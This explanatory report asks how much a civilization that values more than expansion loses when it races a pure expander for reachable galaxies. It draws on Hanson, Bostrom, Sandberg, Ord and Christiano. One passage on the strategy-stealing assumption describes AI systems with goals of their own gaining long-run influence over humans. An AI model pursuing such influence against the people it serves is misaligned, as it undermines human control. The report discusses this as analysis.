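# Do physical limits on cosmic expansion cap what a civilization loses by caring about more than expansion?

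## The question and the background it needs

A recurring question in writing about the far future is whether good values can survive competition. In one version, two civilizations compete for space. One cares only about growth, the other also cares about something else, and the question is how much space the second loses as a result.

The question is usually introduced with a thought experiment. Two advanced civilizations are close together in an otherwise empty universe and start expanding at about the same time. One turns the star systems it reaches into homes for large numbers of people with rich and happy lives. The other wants only to enlarge its territory as fast as possible, and any lives it produces along the way are few or bad. What fraction of the reachable universe (the galaxies that a probe launched now could eventually reach) does each civilization end up with?

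Some writers call the happy civilization the Eudaimonians, from the Greek for a flourishing life, and its neighbour the Locusts. Plainer names are "value-pursuing civilization", for any actor that wants resources for some further end, and "pure expander", for an actor that values only claiming and using up resources as fast as it can. The further end need not be good, so a civilization that wanted to fill the sky with paperclips would also count as value-pursuing.

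An even split with a pure expander would be tolerable for a value-pursuing civilization, half as good as having everything. If the pure expander takes nearly everything, the value-pursuing civilization's plans hardly matter. The competitive cost measures where the outcome falls between these two. It is the share of reachable resources that a value-pursuing civilization loses, to capture or to waste, because it cares about something besides expansion. Two evenly matched pure expanders would also split the universe evenly, so a value-pursuing civilization that gets half has lost nothing because of its values.

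The loss has several parts, and it helps to keep them on separate lines of the account. Count all reachable resources as 1. With equal starts, what the value-pursuing civilization finally has left for its own ends is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2} - (T + B + D + X)$$

T is the territory that the rival captures beyond its own half, and B is what the value-pursuing civilization uses up from its own share to keep pace in the race. D is what it uses to defend its holdings, and X is what fighting destroys, including anything an owner wrecks to keep it from an invader. The sum in brackets is the competitive cost. With invented numbers, if T is 0.05, B is 0.02, D is 0.03 and X is zero, the competitive cost is 0.10 and the civilization keeps 40 percent of the reachable universe for happy lives.

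These terms trade off against one another. A civilization could hold T near zero by burning almost everything it reaches, but then B alone would come close to a half. So the fact that a value-pursuing civilization can keep pace with a pure expander is reassuring only if we also know how much it uses up to do so. A pure expander loses nothing it values when it burns a galaxy to go slightly faster, because it had no other use for the galaxy.

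### Why the loss might be large

The fear behind this question is that evolution will eliminate activities that are good in themselves but do not help anyone to multiply. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Bostrom (2004) explored this fear by imagining minds running on computers that outsource more and more of their functions to specialised modules, such as those for arithmetic, language and running their private affairs. A mind that insisted on doing its own thinking, like a hobbyist who grows their own vegetables, would be less efficient than its competitors and would eventually lose out to them. The result may be a rich and busy economy in which nobody is conscious. In a milder scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except drudgery.

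Bostrom doubts that art and play would last as signals of quality like the peacock's tail. One reason he gives is that advanced agents could hire auditors to inspect each other instead. Another is that much costly signalling is worthless in itself.

Bostrom describes two ways the agents who keep their hobbies could lose. They may run out of resources and die out, or they may live on indefinitely, even in undiminished numbers, while their share of the total wealth shrinks. He counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because the fitness-maximizers would consume "like a ravaging fire" the space, sunlight and matter that others could have put to better use. Secure property rights would not prevent this, since nobody yet owns the rest of the universe. The slower agents could try to claim some of it themselves, but Bostrom notes in a footnote that the fitness-maximizers, whom he assumes to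 be more efficient, would have reached it first.

Bostrom's argument depends a lot on that "by hypothesis." It gives the direction of the drift but little indication of its size, which depends heavily on the number of rounds of selection. If two types start out equal in number and one multiplies 1 percent faster per generation, it will be about 10 percent larger after ten generations and about twenty thousand times larger after a thousand. Bostrom says there is no strong reason either for or against taking the bleak course as the default. His claim about unowned space draws on an earlier model by the economist Robin Hanson of the colonization version of the process, in which settlers use up resources merely to reach further resources first.

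### What an agreement could fix

Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which could tax or restrain the fitness-maximizers. Without a singleton, rivals might still strike a bargain. The more recent debate about whether goodness can compete centers on when a bargain would help.

Suppose the two neighbours are the happy civilization, which wants galaxies as material for people, and the paperclip civilization, which wants them for paperclips. If they race to expand, each burns some of that material, and both end up worse off by their own standards. An arms race has the same effect, because each side builds weapons in response to the other, using material it would rather have spent on people or paperclips. Both therefore have a reason to sign an agreement to slow down. Ensuring that they keep the agreement would be difficult, though perhaps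 less so for advanced minds. Bostrom suggests that such minds might be able to make verifiable, permanent commitments by letting others inspect their motives and fix them in place.

A pure expander in the paperclip civilization's place would burn each galaxy it reached to get to the next one 1 percent sooner. The happy civilization could not offer it anything for stopping, because burning the galaxy is what it wants to do. Nor could the happy civilization fully copy the tactic without destroying what it was competing for. This challenges the debate's "strategy-stealing" assumption, which holds that an actor can copy whatever a rival does to gain power, so that its values put it at no disadvantage. The assumption looks fairly safe between two parties who differ only in what they will eventually do with their winnings, but much less so when one of them wants only to keep expanding.

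The pure expander is a convenient assumption for a pessimist, because its values are those one would design to make bargaining useless. Nobody knows whether anything like it will ever exist. But selection favours those who come to value growth for its own sake, so partial versions are easy to imagine.

If agreement cannot remove the disadvantage, the remaining remedy is to stop such actors from arising or growing strong. That is alarming, because it could mean banning whole classes of minds or policing who may settle where. Bostrom thinks that reliably preventing fitness-maximizers from appearing might require a static society in which nobody may experiment or change. The physics matters because whether anyone should consider such measures depends a good deal on whether the competitive loss is closer to 1 percent or to everything.

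### What both civilizations can build

This report assumes throughout that nothing travels faster than light and that both civilizations have mature technology. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018), a study of how fast such civilizations could settle the universe, makes and explains both assumptions. If ships could outrun light, the resulting time-travel effects would leave "as early as possible" without a clear meaning, and there would be no race to analyse. Maturity means that a civilization can carry out and automate anything that already happens in nature, and can convert mass into energy freely. Neither side can therefore win by inventing a better engine partway through, so any lead has to come from how the two sides use what they have. Sandberg also assumes that nobody can profitably seize a system once someone else holds it, but that is a claim about warfare and needs its own argument.

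Civilizations in this race would expand using self-replicating probes, or von Neumann probes, which build copies of themselves and their launchers from material at their destination. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what a campaign with such probes might involve. A launcher at home sends the probe towards another galaxy, so the probe doesn't have to carry fuel for its departure. It coasts for millions or billions of years, mostly inert. It has to carry whatever it needs to brake on arrival. It then lands on an asteroid or planet, collects starlight, mines the rock and starts building copies, which go on to other stars in that galaxy or to further galaxies.

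Armstrong and Sandberg take their upper limit for the mass of the part that does the copying from a 1980 design by Robert Freitas, which weighs 500 tons and needs 500 years to reproduce itself. Their own working figure is 30 grams. They compare this with an acorn, which can weigh about a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. An asteroid is a harsher environment than a forest floor, and no one knows how to build the 30-gram version. They claim only that known physics permits it and that nature already does something similar.

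Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that, on these assumptions, about six hours of the sun's output would be enough to launch probes towards every reachable galaxy. So both neighbours have enough energy to enter the race. If they differ at all, it is in how fast their probes travel and what the probes do when they land.

### Why only part of the universe is within reach

Distant galaxies are moving away from ours, and the farther away they are, the faster they recede. *The Expanding Universe* (Davis, 2025) gives the rule as v = HD, where v is the recession speed, H is the current expansion rate and D is the distance. The standard analogy is a rubber band with marks on it. As the band stretches, all the marks move apart, and marks twice as far apart separate twice as fast. Galaxies likewise stay roughly in place while the space between them grows, so very distant ones can recede faster than light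 without violating relativity.

Gravity can hold nearby galaxies together as space expands. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, compares a cluster of galaxies to weights joined by a spring on a rubber sheet. If the spring is strong enough, the weights stay together when the sheet is stretched. Our galaxy belongs to a group of about 55 that gravity will hold together, while expansion will carry everything else away.

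Since ordinary distances keep changing, cosmologists often use comoving distance, which they measure on a grid that stretches with the universe, so that a galaxy keeps the same coordinate. Call the size of the universe relative to today a(t), so that a is 1 now and 2 when all the large distances have doubled. A light ray always covers one light-year per year of ordinary space, but on the grid it covers only 1/a(t) light-years per year. Seen against the galaxies, it slows down. The furthest grid distance that it can ever cover, starting now, is

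$$\chi_{\max} = c\int_{\text{now}}^{\infty}\frac{dt}{a(t)}$$

A traveller's reach has a limit only if this sum is finite. In the standard model of cosmology the expansion is accelerating, and Ord gives a long-run rate at which lengths double every 12 billion years. Once that rate has set in, light crosses some stretch of the grid in 12 billion years, half as much in the next 12 billion, a quarter as much in the 12 billion after that, and so on. All the stretches together add up to only twice the first one. If a(t) instead grew no faster than in proportion to time, the sum would have no limit, and a traveller could eventually reach any galaxy.

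The acceleration of cosmic expansion limits how far civilizations can spread. Davis and other cosmologists call this limit the event horizon. Ord calls the region inside it the affectable universe, and estimates that it has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years and contains some 20 billion galaxies. The slower a probe travels, the smaller the region it can reach. Acceleration also limits how long civilizations can keep spreading from one group of galaxies to another. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years even light from our group will be unable to reach any other, and that other groups will become isolated at around the same time.

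Most of the galaxies a civilization could reach are far away, because volume grows as the cube of distance and matter has much the same density everywhere on scales above a few hundred million light-years. The inner half of a sphere's radius holds only an eighth of its volume, while the outermost tenth holds 27 percent. Sandberg notes that a randomly chosen place in a sphere lies, on average, three quarters of the way from the centre to the surface. Two civilizations that start a few light-years apart would compete for almost exactly the same sphere, and most of its volume is near the rim, where they arrive last and the faster one has had the most time to build a lead.

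All of this assumes that the acceleration continues, which is less certain than it seemed a few years ago. Whatever drives the acceleration is called dark energy, and the standard model treats it as constant. Recent galaxy maps from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), combined with other data, hint that it changes over time. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Energy in the DESI Era*, put the strength of the hint at roughly 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the data used, and describe the case as "far from conclusive".

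Even if dark energy changes over time, the number of galaxies a civilization can reach may still be limited. This depends on the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, which is −1 in the standard model. Ord notes that for any constant ratio between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and the number of reachable galaxies stays finite. Above −1/3, the limit disappears. *Does DESI point towards transient cosmic acceleration?* (2026) examines a model of this kind, in which the present acceleration is temporary and the expansion later slows. The evidence for this model over the standard one is inconclusive with two of the paper's three supernova catalogues and weak with the third, so the possibility does not yet justify dropping the limit.

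Ord suspects that a civilization's actual holdings would be finite even if there were no limit on how far it could travel, because most matter may have decayed before late travellers reached it and other civilizations would eventually surround it. But without that limit, the faster of the two neighbours could keep widening its lead, however small its advantage in speed.

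## How competition at the frontier uses up resources

The worry that settlers would burn up what they reach comes from *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998), a paper about why nobody has seen any aliens. Hanson wanted an economic model to replace astronomers' intuitions about how advanced civilizations behave. Nobody knows what such civilizations value, so he looked for a model that didn't require knowing. If many groups of colonists with different habits set out, their descendants keep spreading for a very long time, and nothing outruns light, then whoever is at the outer edge by then must come from a line that moved as fast as any line could sustain. An outsider can therefore work out how the colonists at the edge behave without knowing anything about their art, politics or ethics.

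Space in the model is nearly empty, with resources concentrated at "oases" such as stars. A "seed", which is a self-replicating probe under another name, lands at an oasis and grows into a colony. After a stay of s years the colony has resources R to spend, net of the fixed cost of building a launcher. Each seed costs C, so the colony can launch R/C of them. Many will break down or hit dust on the way, and A is the number that must set out on a flight of length x for one to arrive. The average number of successful offspring per colony, which Hanson calls generational growth, is therefore

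$$G = \frac{R}{C \cdot A}$$

If a colony can build 64 seeds and one in 16 survives the flight, G is 4. A generation lasts T = s + x/v years, where v is the speed of the seeds and s includes the time they need to brake. The line advances at an average speed of x/T, which is less than v because of the stops.

### Why one seed survives at the leading edge

One might expect the front to belong to whoever multiplies fastest. In fact colonists at the very front do not multiply at all. A line with a G of 4 has slack. It could launch a little earlier with fewer seeds, or aim a little further and lose more of them, and still replace itself. Any branch that does so pulls ahead and reaches the empty oases first, and the line it left behind is no longer at the front. This continues until there is no slack left to use. A line with G below 1 dies out, so the colonists who remain at the leading edge are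 the ones whose choices solve

$$\max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{subject to} \quad G \geq 1$$

and for them G is exactly 1. Of all the seeds that an oasis sends out, on average one survives to found a new colony.

In this example with invented numbers, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and accidents destroy half of the remaining seeds every ten light-years. A colony can produce 4 seeds after 20 years, 64 after 40 and 256 after 100. Its growth slows as it uses up the best material. The table shows, for each length of stay, the longest flight on which the colony can expect one seed to survive.

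| Stay (years) | Seeds launched | Longest flight with one survivor (light-years) | Flight time (years) | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20 | 40 | 0.333c |
| 40 | 64 | 60 | 120 | 0.375c |
| 100 | 256 | 80 | 160 | 0.308c |

The best of these choices is to stay 40 years. Leaving after 20 means too many short hops, and staying for 100 wastes time on slow growth. Suppose a more cautious line also stays 40 years but sends its 64 seeds only 40 light-years. Four survive, so the line quadruples every generation, but it advances at only 0.333c. After 10,000 light-years, it is about 3,300 years behind the faster line.

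Hanson derives the exact balance. If g is the colony's proportional growth rate when it launches and m is the proportional rate at which seeds die per light-year, then at the leading edge

$$s \cdot g = x \cdot m$$

In the example, m is about 0.07 and x is 60, so staying 40 years is best if the colony is still growing by about 10 percent a year when it launches. Hanson also shows that when m is constant, frontier colonists never leave before their growth has begun to slow.

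At G = 1, all the resources a colony puts into seeds produce one successor. In the example, 63 of every 64 seeds are lost. Better engineering changes the number of seeds more than the total resources used. With constant mortality, a trillion plain seeds are worth as much at the leading edge as a million seeds that penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that penetrate twice as far again. Frontier colonists would therefore put up to a million times as many resources into each seed to get the first doubling, and the oasis would still use everything it had available.

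### What happens behind the edge

Most colonists do not stay at the edge for long. A late launch or a slow landing sets a family back, and it finds itself among oases that others have already taken. Hanson assumes that these colonists keep their ancestors' priorities and still want descendants near the front. He writes the value U of founding a colony at a given place and time as

$$U_{\text{here}} = \max\,(G \cdot Q \cdot U_{\text{next}})$$

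where Q is the chance that a seed finds its target unoccupied, and the colonists choose the stay, distance, speed and toughness that make the product largest. At the edge Q is 1. Further back it falls, and the colonists adjust. They stay longer before launching, accept poorer kinds of oasis and spend more on finding out which ones are free. If they cannot change how tough their seeds are, they send more of them and send them more slowly. Their numbers grow from one generation to the next, but on average each generation falls further behind.

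With some simplifications the model has an explicit solution. Hanson treats the frontier as a wave that keeps its shape as it moves, fixes the speed and toughness of the seeds, and lets growth and mortality rates change in a straight line. When conditions change little from one generation to the next, the result is

$$Q = e^{-(\Delta e)^2/2K}$$

Here Δe is the ground a generation loses relative to the wave, and K is a constant that is larger when growth slows gently. Colonists whose seeds find an empty oasis 61 percent of the time lose √K per generation. At 14 percent they lose twice as much, and at 1 percent three times as much. A family that has dropped into a crowded region therefore falls behind faster and faster.

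Hanson finds that almost all the seeds leave an oasis in a single exodus, when growth there has fallen to the rate at which delay reduces the value of a launch. Some colonists stay behind, but if the exodus damages the local economy, they want to leave as soon as possible. Hanson's essay *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), published ten years later, describes stragglers who would give up a safe middling speed for a small chance of a very high one, because only such a gamble could return them to the front.

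### How much the fire consumes

Hanson compares the whole process to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Frontier colonists leave resources behind because they have a minimum acceptable growth rate. They skip any oasis that grows more slowly than that, and at the oases they use, they leave any material that takes too long to exploit. Enclosing a star to catch all its light might take too long. Hanson saw this as an attraction of the model, because a colonization wave could have passed through long ago and left the stars shining. A survey of 230 nearby sunlike stars had found that less than 1 percent of each star's light was being intercepted.

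How much a civilization loses to competition depends heavily on what the race leaves unburned. Neither of Hanson's papers estimates the fraction of resources that the race consumes. The title *Burning the Cosmic Commons* suggests nearly all of them, but the model is also compatible with a tiny fraction. A colony that caught all the light from a sunlike star for 40 years and spent it all on seeds would have used about four billionths of the light that the star gives off in ten billion years. If the colony could take the star apart and convert its mass to energy within those 40 years, the loss could be close to total. So B, the part of the loss to competition that a civilization burns to keep pace, depends on how quickly anyone can get at most of a star's energy and whether they can use it in the race.

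Hanson mentions that slower waves might follow the first, living on material that the first wave left behind because it was too slow to use. He counts this among the main gaps in his analysis, though he gives a rule of thumb. A second wave from the same origin that moves at 79 percent of the first wave's speed reaches about half the volume, since 0.79 cubed is 0.49. A civilization that cares about more than expansion might therefore lose the race outright and still inherit much of the universe, except for the material the first wave used up.

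In the 2008 essay, the regions behind the front go to people who were once at the front themselves. Colonists can divert a tiny fraction of the resources at oases far behind the front and stay competitive for a long time. If a few of them settle instead of chasing the front, they can develop the oasis, send seeds to deserted ones nearby, and fairly soon fill a region that would otherwise be a ruin. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can repel invaders with few resources, so what a region looks like long afterwards depends mainly on which early arrivals left settlers behind. The race selects only weakly against leaving settlers, so he thinks the outcome could be more or less arbitrary.

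That helps anyone who could use the resources left in a galaxy, but Hanson's racers use up less than a pure expander would. They care about reaching the front and ignore whatever cannot help them get there. An actor that valued consumption for its own sake would come back and consume what the racers left behind.

### What the result depends on

In 2008, Hanson gave at least a 5 percent chance that his package of assumptions would apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants a million years from now. He assumes, among other things, that technology has stopped improving and is available to everyone, and that no single colony gains much by coordinating with its neighbours. He also assumes that the first seed to land at an oasis owns it, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty one. His 1998 model leaves out any differences in the resources needed for defence.

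The selection argument also works only if colonists differ from one another and pass their temperaments down to their descendants. If they all start alike, new types have to arise by mutation, which may be rare among minds that copy themselves digitally. The argument also requires many generations, so the length of each hop matters. The 2008 essay explicitly rules out a seed that can reliably and rapidly cross a million light-years in one voyage, so colonists have to stop often, and each stop adds another round of selection.

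Sandberg objects that Hanson's short hops give evolutionary pressure many generations to work on, whereas probes that fly directly to distant galaxies go through very few. In the earlier example, one type multiplies 1 percent faster per generation than its rivals. Crossing the 100,000 light-years of the Milky Way in hops of 60 light-years takes about 1,700 generations, enough for that type's numbers relative to its rivals to grow more than ten-million-fold. Sandberg suggests that stops on an intergalactic journey might be some 330 million light-years apart, about the width of the great voids between galaxies. That allows about 50 stops on the way to the edge of the reachable universe, over which the same 1 percent advantage compounds to 64 percent. If probes instead fly directly from home to each galaxy and then make one more trip to its stars, there are only two generations and the advantage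 comes to 2 percent.

Sandberg does not claim that this settles the matter. He and Armstrong worked out their long-range plan to show that such settlement is possible, and they did not design it for speed. Rivals in a hurry might choose a different design. The forum post *Relativistic Colonization* suggests one, on the grounds that it is wasteful for a probe to spend millions of years inert. The probe's inhabitants could instead gather matter on the way, build copies without stopping and research how to go faster. Such a probe could spread out before arriving and take a whole galaxy at once, while an inert one would still need tens of thousands of years to hop between the stars. It would also bring back Hanson's many generations, now at close to the speed of light, and the post concludes that perhaps most of the reachable resources would end up as rocket exhaust.

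To use matter in space, the travellers must either bring it up to their own speed or slow down to collect it, and both take a great deal of energy. A commenter on the post points out that a straight flight at 0.99c would beat one at 0.999c that detours through a series of refuelling stops. The author accepts that matching speeds takes a lot of energy, but replies that the stops could be rare, with probes competing to make as few as possible. But making few stops also means having few generations, so Sandberg's objection still holds fairly well.

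Having few generations protects a value-pursuing civilization from slowly turning into a racer, or from being overrun by racers that its own colonies produce. It gives less protection against a rival that wants to win from the beginning, as a pure expander next door does by definition. Hanson used selection to explain how a mixed crowd of colonists becomes a frontier full of racers. But he notes in his 2008 essay that some personalities might want to win the race at any cost, and that they would work out the best strategy in far more detail than his model does. If enough of the first colonists are like this, the frontier reaches the same state without a long evolution.

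### Dividing the territory in advance

Competitors do not have to race if they can agree on who gets what. Two neighbours who both want resources for some further purpose could divide the galaxies between them before either launches, each taking those on its own side. Neither would then have a rival within its half, so each could choose the speed that suits its purposes. The only remaining reason to hurry would be the expansion of the universe.

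A simple contest of the kind economists use for lobbying and lawsuits shows what the agreement is worth. Let the home galaxy and one empty galaxy make up all the resources there are, each counting for half. Both civilizations start with half of the home galaxy, or 0.25 of the total. If ours spends a on the race and the rival spends b, and each wins a share of the empty galaxy equal to its share of the spending, we end up with

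$$S = (0.25 - a) + 0.5 \cdot \frac{a}{a+b}$$

With an agreement, neither side spends anything and each keeps 0.5. Without one, and with a rival that wants its resources for paperclips, each side's best response to the other is to spend 0.125. They still split the empty galaxy evenly, but each has used up half of what it started with and S is 0.375, so both would prefer the agreement.

A pure expander spends its whole 0.25. Our best reply is to spend about 0.10, which wins us less than a third of the empty galaxy and leaves us with 0.29. In the previous section's account, T and B are each about 0.10, so we lose 0.21 to competition. This rival would gain nothing from an even split, which would cut its territory from about 60 percent to 50. We could offer it more than 60 percent and still come out ahead, if it cared only about how much it claimed and we could trust it to keep the deal. If it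 also cares about how fast it expands, even that offer would fail. Carlsmith (2025), in a talk on whether goodness can compete, compares the situation to playing against a program that always defects. Holding back can be a virtue when the other side might do the same, but it is pointless when the other side values defection itself.

These figures depend heavily on the rule for dividing the prize. Under that rule, more spending always wins more territory, but if returns fall off quickly, the pure expander gains little from its extra spending.

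Enforcing an agreement is also harder than signing one. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce claims to empty oases, and he thinks enforcement is especially hard against seeds that travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Suppose a cheat launches a probe at 0.99c and the other side finds out ten years later. A warning sent immediately at the speed of light takes another 990 years to catch the probe, and a pursuer at 0.999c takes about 1,100. The 2008 essay adds that long-range weapons are easier to dodge the further they have to travel. Hanson therefore thinks that coordination has to happen early, while the home economy is growing fast and later, richer expeditions can overrun anyone who left without permission. They become less able to do this once growth slows. In the 1998 model, slowing growth also makes it worthwhile to leave, so the serious departures may begin at about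 the time that home loses the ability to punish them.

Sandberg starts out more optimistic but reaches a similar conclusion. He finds no support for the idea that large-scale settlement must waste significant resources. But coordination cannot be enforced over large distances, and he warns of major waste if settlers lose contact before they have good ground rules.

The research group Forethought proposes in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) that every probe carry a superintelligent AI to enforce the agreed rules against racing. Punishing violations afterwards is hopeless between galaxies, since the neighbours may take millions of years to learn of a violation and would each prefer that somebody else dealt with it. The AI would stay more powerful than anything else in the colony that the probe founds. It would stop any new probe from leaving without a copy of itself on board, and would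 hold back any launch that broke the rules.

For two neighbours who have divided space between them, this would make their agreement more like a physical constraint than a promise. It would also be dangerous, because a bad set of rules could become permanent and a flaw shared by every copy of the enforcer would expose every colony at once. Building the enforcers to different designs reduces the risk of a shared flaw but makes it more likely that at least one is defective. Each enforcer might also have to watch every large industrial site in its star system. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the enforcers would stick to a narrow code. It suggests that they could switch themselves off once the settled galaxies have drifted out of contact, because the colonies would then have no one to compete with.

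Forethought is also unsure how much racing would waste, because it does not know whether anyone could harvest most of a star's energy quickly enough to launch probes with it. And the scheme works only on probes whose builders accept it. A pure expander would leave the enforcer off its probes, so the others would have to stop it before its first launch or race it.

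## Expanding first and spending later

A pure expander will not agree to slow down, so a neighboring value-pursuing civilization has to race it. The value-pursuing civilization can expand just as fast and put off its own spending until speed no longer gains it anything. It can then use the resources it holds for happy lives. This policy, called deferral, is the main reason to think that a pure expander's advantage might be tiny.

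Under deferral, each settlement can turn to its own ends once it has launched its probes and can do little more for the frontier, so not everyone has to wait ten billion years until the last galaxy is reached. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, six hours of sunlight provides enough energy for all the launches, so the home system could begin supporting happy lives almost at once. Frontier colonists who travel in short hops would be busy for longer, but the settlers Hanson imagines staying behind after the exodus already practise a form of deferral.

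The argument for expanding first and spending later depends on four claims. First, a probe that carries a purpose travels almost as fast as one that doesn't. Second, the race ends before this small difference in speed can add up. Third, the purpose survives the journey. Fourth, burning resources for speed helps mainly at the beginning, when both sides would do it. The fourth claim matters because burning resources is the one tactic that destroys what the value-pursuing civilization wants. The argument also assumes that settlers can keep what they have claimed.

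### What a purpose weighs

A probe has to cross intergalactic space, mine an unfamiliar rock and build factories and launchers without outside help. The software for this, including star maps and an engineering library, might fill an exabyte (a billion gigabytes). If instructions about what to do after the race take up one gigabyte, enough for the text of about a thousand long novels, the probe carries a billionth more data. If its engine, shielding and machinery weigh a thousand times as much as its data store, the instructions make the whole probe about a trillionth heavier.

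Suppose also that a trillionth more mass makes it a trillionth slower. While the pure expander's probe covers ten billion light-years, the other falls behind by

$$10^{10} \text{ light-years} \times 10^{-12} = 0.01 \text{ light-years}$$

Near the speed of light, that means arriving about four days late after ten billion years. This slightly overstates the delay, because for a fixed launch energy, a given percentage increase in mass reduces speed by at most half that percentage. Dust, detours and the uneven spacing of galaxies would affect the arrival time far more.

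These inputs are guesses, but the conclusion does not depend on them much. Data might make up a large part of the mass of a very light probe, such as one built around a 30-gram replicator. Even if the probe were nothing but data, the extra gigabyte would make it a billionth heavier, and it would fall ten light-years behind. That is not much more than the initial distance between the two neighbours.

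If the happy civilization defers its spending, it first builds the same probes as the pure expander, then builds its houses later. It would fall behind in the number of probes if it turned rocks into houses from the start while the pure expander turned them into more probes.

The colony's instructions could be even shorter if they were only to obey signed orders from home. Orders travel at the speed of light, so they can overtake any probe. The home civilization would have nearly two billion years to decide before it was too late for orders to reach a galaxy at nine tenths of the maximum range. But anyone who later took over at home, or learned to forge the signature, would also control the colonies.

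A penalty of a trillionth is harmless only because the accelerating expansion of the universe ends the race after some billions of light-years, when the slower probes are still just a few light-days behind. If reachable galaxies went on forever, probes would eventually have travelled a trillion trillion light-years, and the slower ones would be a trillion light-years behind. By then the faster civilization would have surrounded the slower one and taken nearly everything beyond it.

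### Copying a rival's strategy

Deferral applies the strategy-stealing assumption. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, stated it for a contest between people and AI systems with goals of their own. He supposed that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning power and resources that can serve any end later. He offered this as a premise for further arguments and did not try to prove it.

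The name comes from a proof that the player who moves second can't have a strategy that always wins in games like noughts and crosses, where an extra mark on the board never hurts. Suppose the second player had such a strategy. The first player could put a mark anywhere, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if moving second, making another arbitrary mark if the strategy ever called for the ignored square. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. The proof doesn't require knowing how to play well.

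Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* (2017), the forerunner of Christiano's essay, extends the idea to dividing a prize among many players. The shares always add up to 1, and the rules treat every player alike. Suppose 80 of 100 players form a coalition against the other 20. The 80 split into four teams of 20, and each team independently plays the same mixture of actions as the rival 20. All five teams are then in identical positions, so each expects a fifth of the prize. The coalition can therefore expect at least four fifths.

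Two equal neighbours can each secure half in the same way, but a minority has no such guarantee. Taylor describes a game that rewards only those who choose the most popular action. A majority that secretly agrees on a randomly chosen action will take almost everything, because outsiders can only guess which action it chose.

The theorem has demanding conditions. The copier has to know what the rival is doing, and the copied strategy has to suit the copier's own position. If a neighbour settles the galaxy nearest to it, the copier should settle its own nearest galaxy, which may be a different one. Taylor leaves open how to translate strategies between positions in general. The prize also has to be a fixed total, so that whatever one side loses, the other gains.

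Without a fixed total, two players with identical options can end up unequal. Suppose either civilization can trigger a gamble that gives it everything with a 60 percent chance and otherwise destroys everything. The happy civilization moves first. It values its own victory at 3, destruction at 0, and the rival's victory at 2, because it cares somewhat about the lives the rival would create. The rival values its own victory at 3 and anything else at 0. If neither gambles, each has an even chance of winning.

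The rival would gamble on its turn, since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The happy civilization can foresee this, so it surrenders, which is worth 2 to it. Gambling first is worth 1.8, and passing the turn is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. It could have taken the same gamble as the rival, but it cared too much about the result to use the gamble as a threat.

In the race to the galaxies, copying works well between neighbours who start from equal positions, understand each other's methods and want resources for later use. It works less well the more destructive the contest is. Some values also rule out certain tactics, no matter how much those tactics would gain.

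### Who can wait

Hanson has accepted that putting off spending would work for a civilization that controls a large part of the early frontier, if it is patient enough to compete as aggressively as everyone else first. He says this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. That is a demanding condition for people, but programming a probe to be patient is a different problem from finding a patient person.

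Christiano had already argued in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that natural selection favours patience in the long run. Anyone who cares about the future has a reason to survive and gather resources, whatever they want the resources for. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people would expand first and make people happy later, rather than let a neighbour fill the universe with copies of itself.

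History doesn't look much like this, and Christiano offers two explanations. Animals rarely plan backwards from a distant goal, so they could only evolve direct drives to multiply. People also cannot pass on their values reliably, because children form their own and a charitable foundation's values drift back towards those of the people it can hire. Minds that planned far ahead and copied themselves exactly would have neither problem. Selection among them would not depend on their values, except that it would favour those who cared most about the distant future.

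Christiano's planners wait, while the hobbyists whom Bostrom expected competition to eliminate spend on their hobbies during the competition, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. Whether Bostrom or Christiano is right about our descendants depends on whether patient minds with stable values arrive in time. A commenter on the 2013 essay doubted that the first such minds people could build would be efficient enough to survive against other designs. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a later paper, challenges all three premises of Christiano's wider argument and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain.

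Even a single period of impatience can lose a civilization a lot. In the 2019 essay, Christiano allowed that AI systems might care more about the long term than people do, and so gain a one-time advantage in influence over it. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the assumption, replied that a one-time advantage could still lose us much of the potential value of the universe. This warning is fair for the two neighbours, because the first launches matter most and a civilization that enjoys itself for a while before starting cannot go back and make them.

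### Keeping the purpose intact

Even if the civilization is patient, its instructions have to last for billions of years and survive every copy the probes make of themselves. Living things accumulate mutations over much shorter times. If a probe lost its instructions for what to do later but kept the ones for expansion, its descendants would be pure expanders.

Digital data is much easier to preserve. In the simplest scheme, a machine stores each bit three times, so that a 1 becomes 111. If radiation flips one copy and leaves 101, the machine takes a majority vote and restores the 111. An error gets through only if two of the three copies flip between checks.

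In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that advanced AI could hold an institution's goals steady for an extremely long time. When a reader asked how much redundancy this would take, Finnveden estimated it for a petabyte (a million gigabytes) stored for a billion years. He assumed that each copy of a bit has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day, a rate for ordinary computer memory, and that the machine corrects the copies by majority vote once a day.

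With a single copy, a given bit has only a 0.4 percent chance of never flipping in a billion years. With three copies, a bit is almost always safe, but a petabyte has so many bits that one or two million errors would still get through. With five copies, the chance of even one error in the petabyte is about 1 in 10,000. Finnveden then adds backups at five separate sites in case an accident destroys a whole machine, which makes 25 copies in all.

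On the earlier figures, carrying 25 copies of a one-gigabyte instruction would still set a probe back by only a quarter of a light-year in ten billion light-years. A reader of the post worried that using 24/25 of all storage for backups would make a civilization less competitive, but Finnveden answered that only a few crucial files need this many copies.

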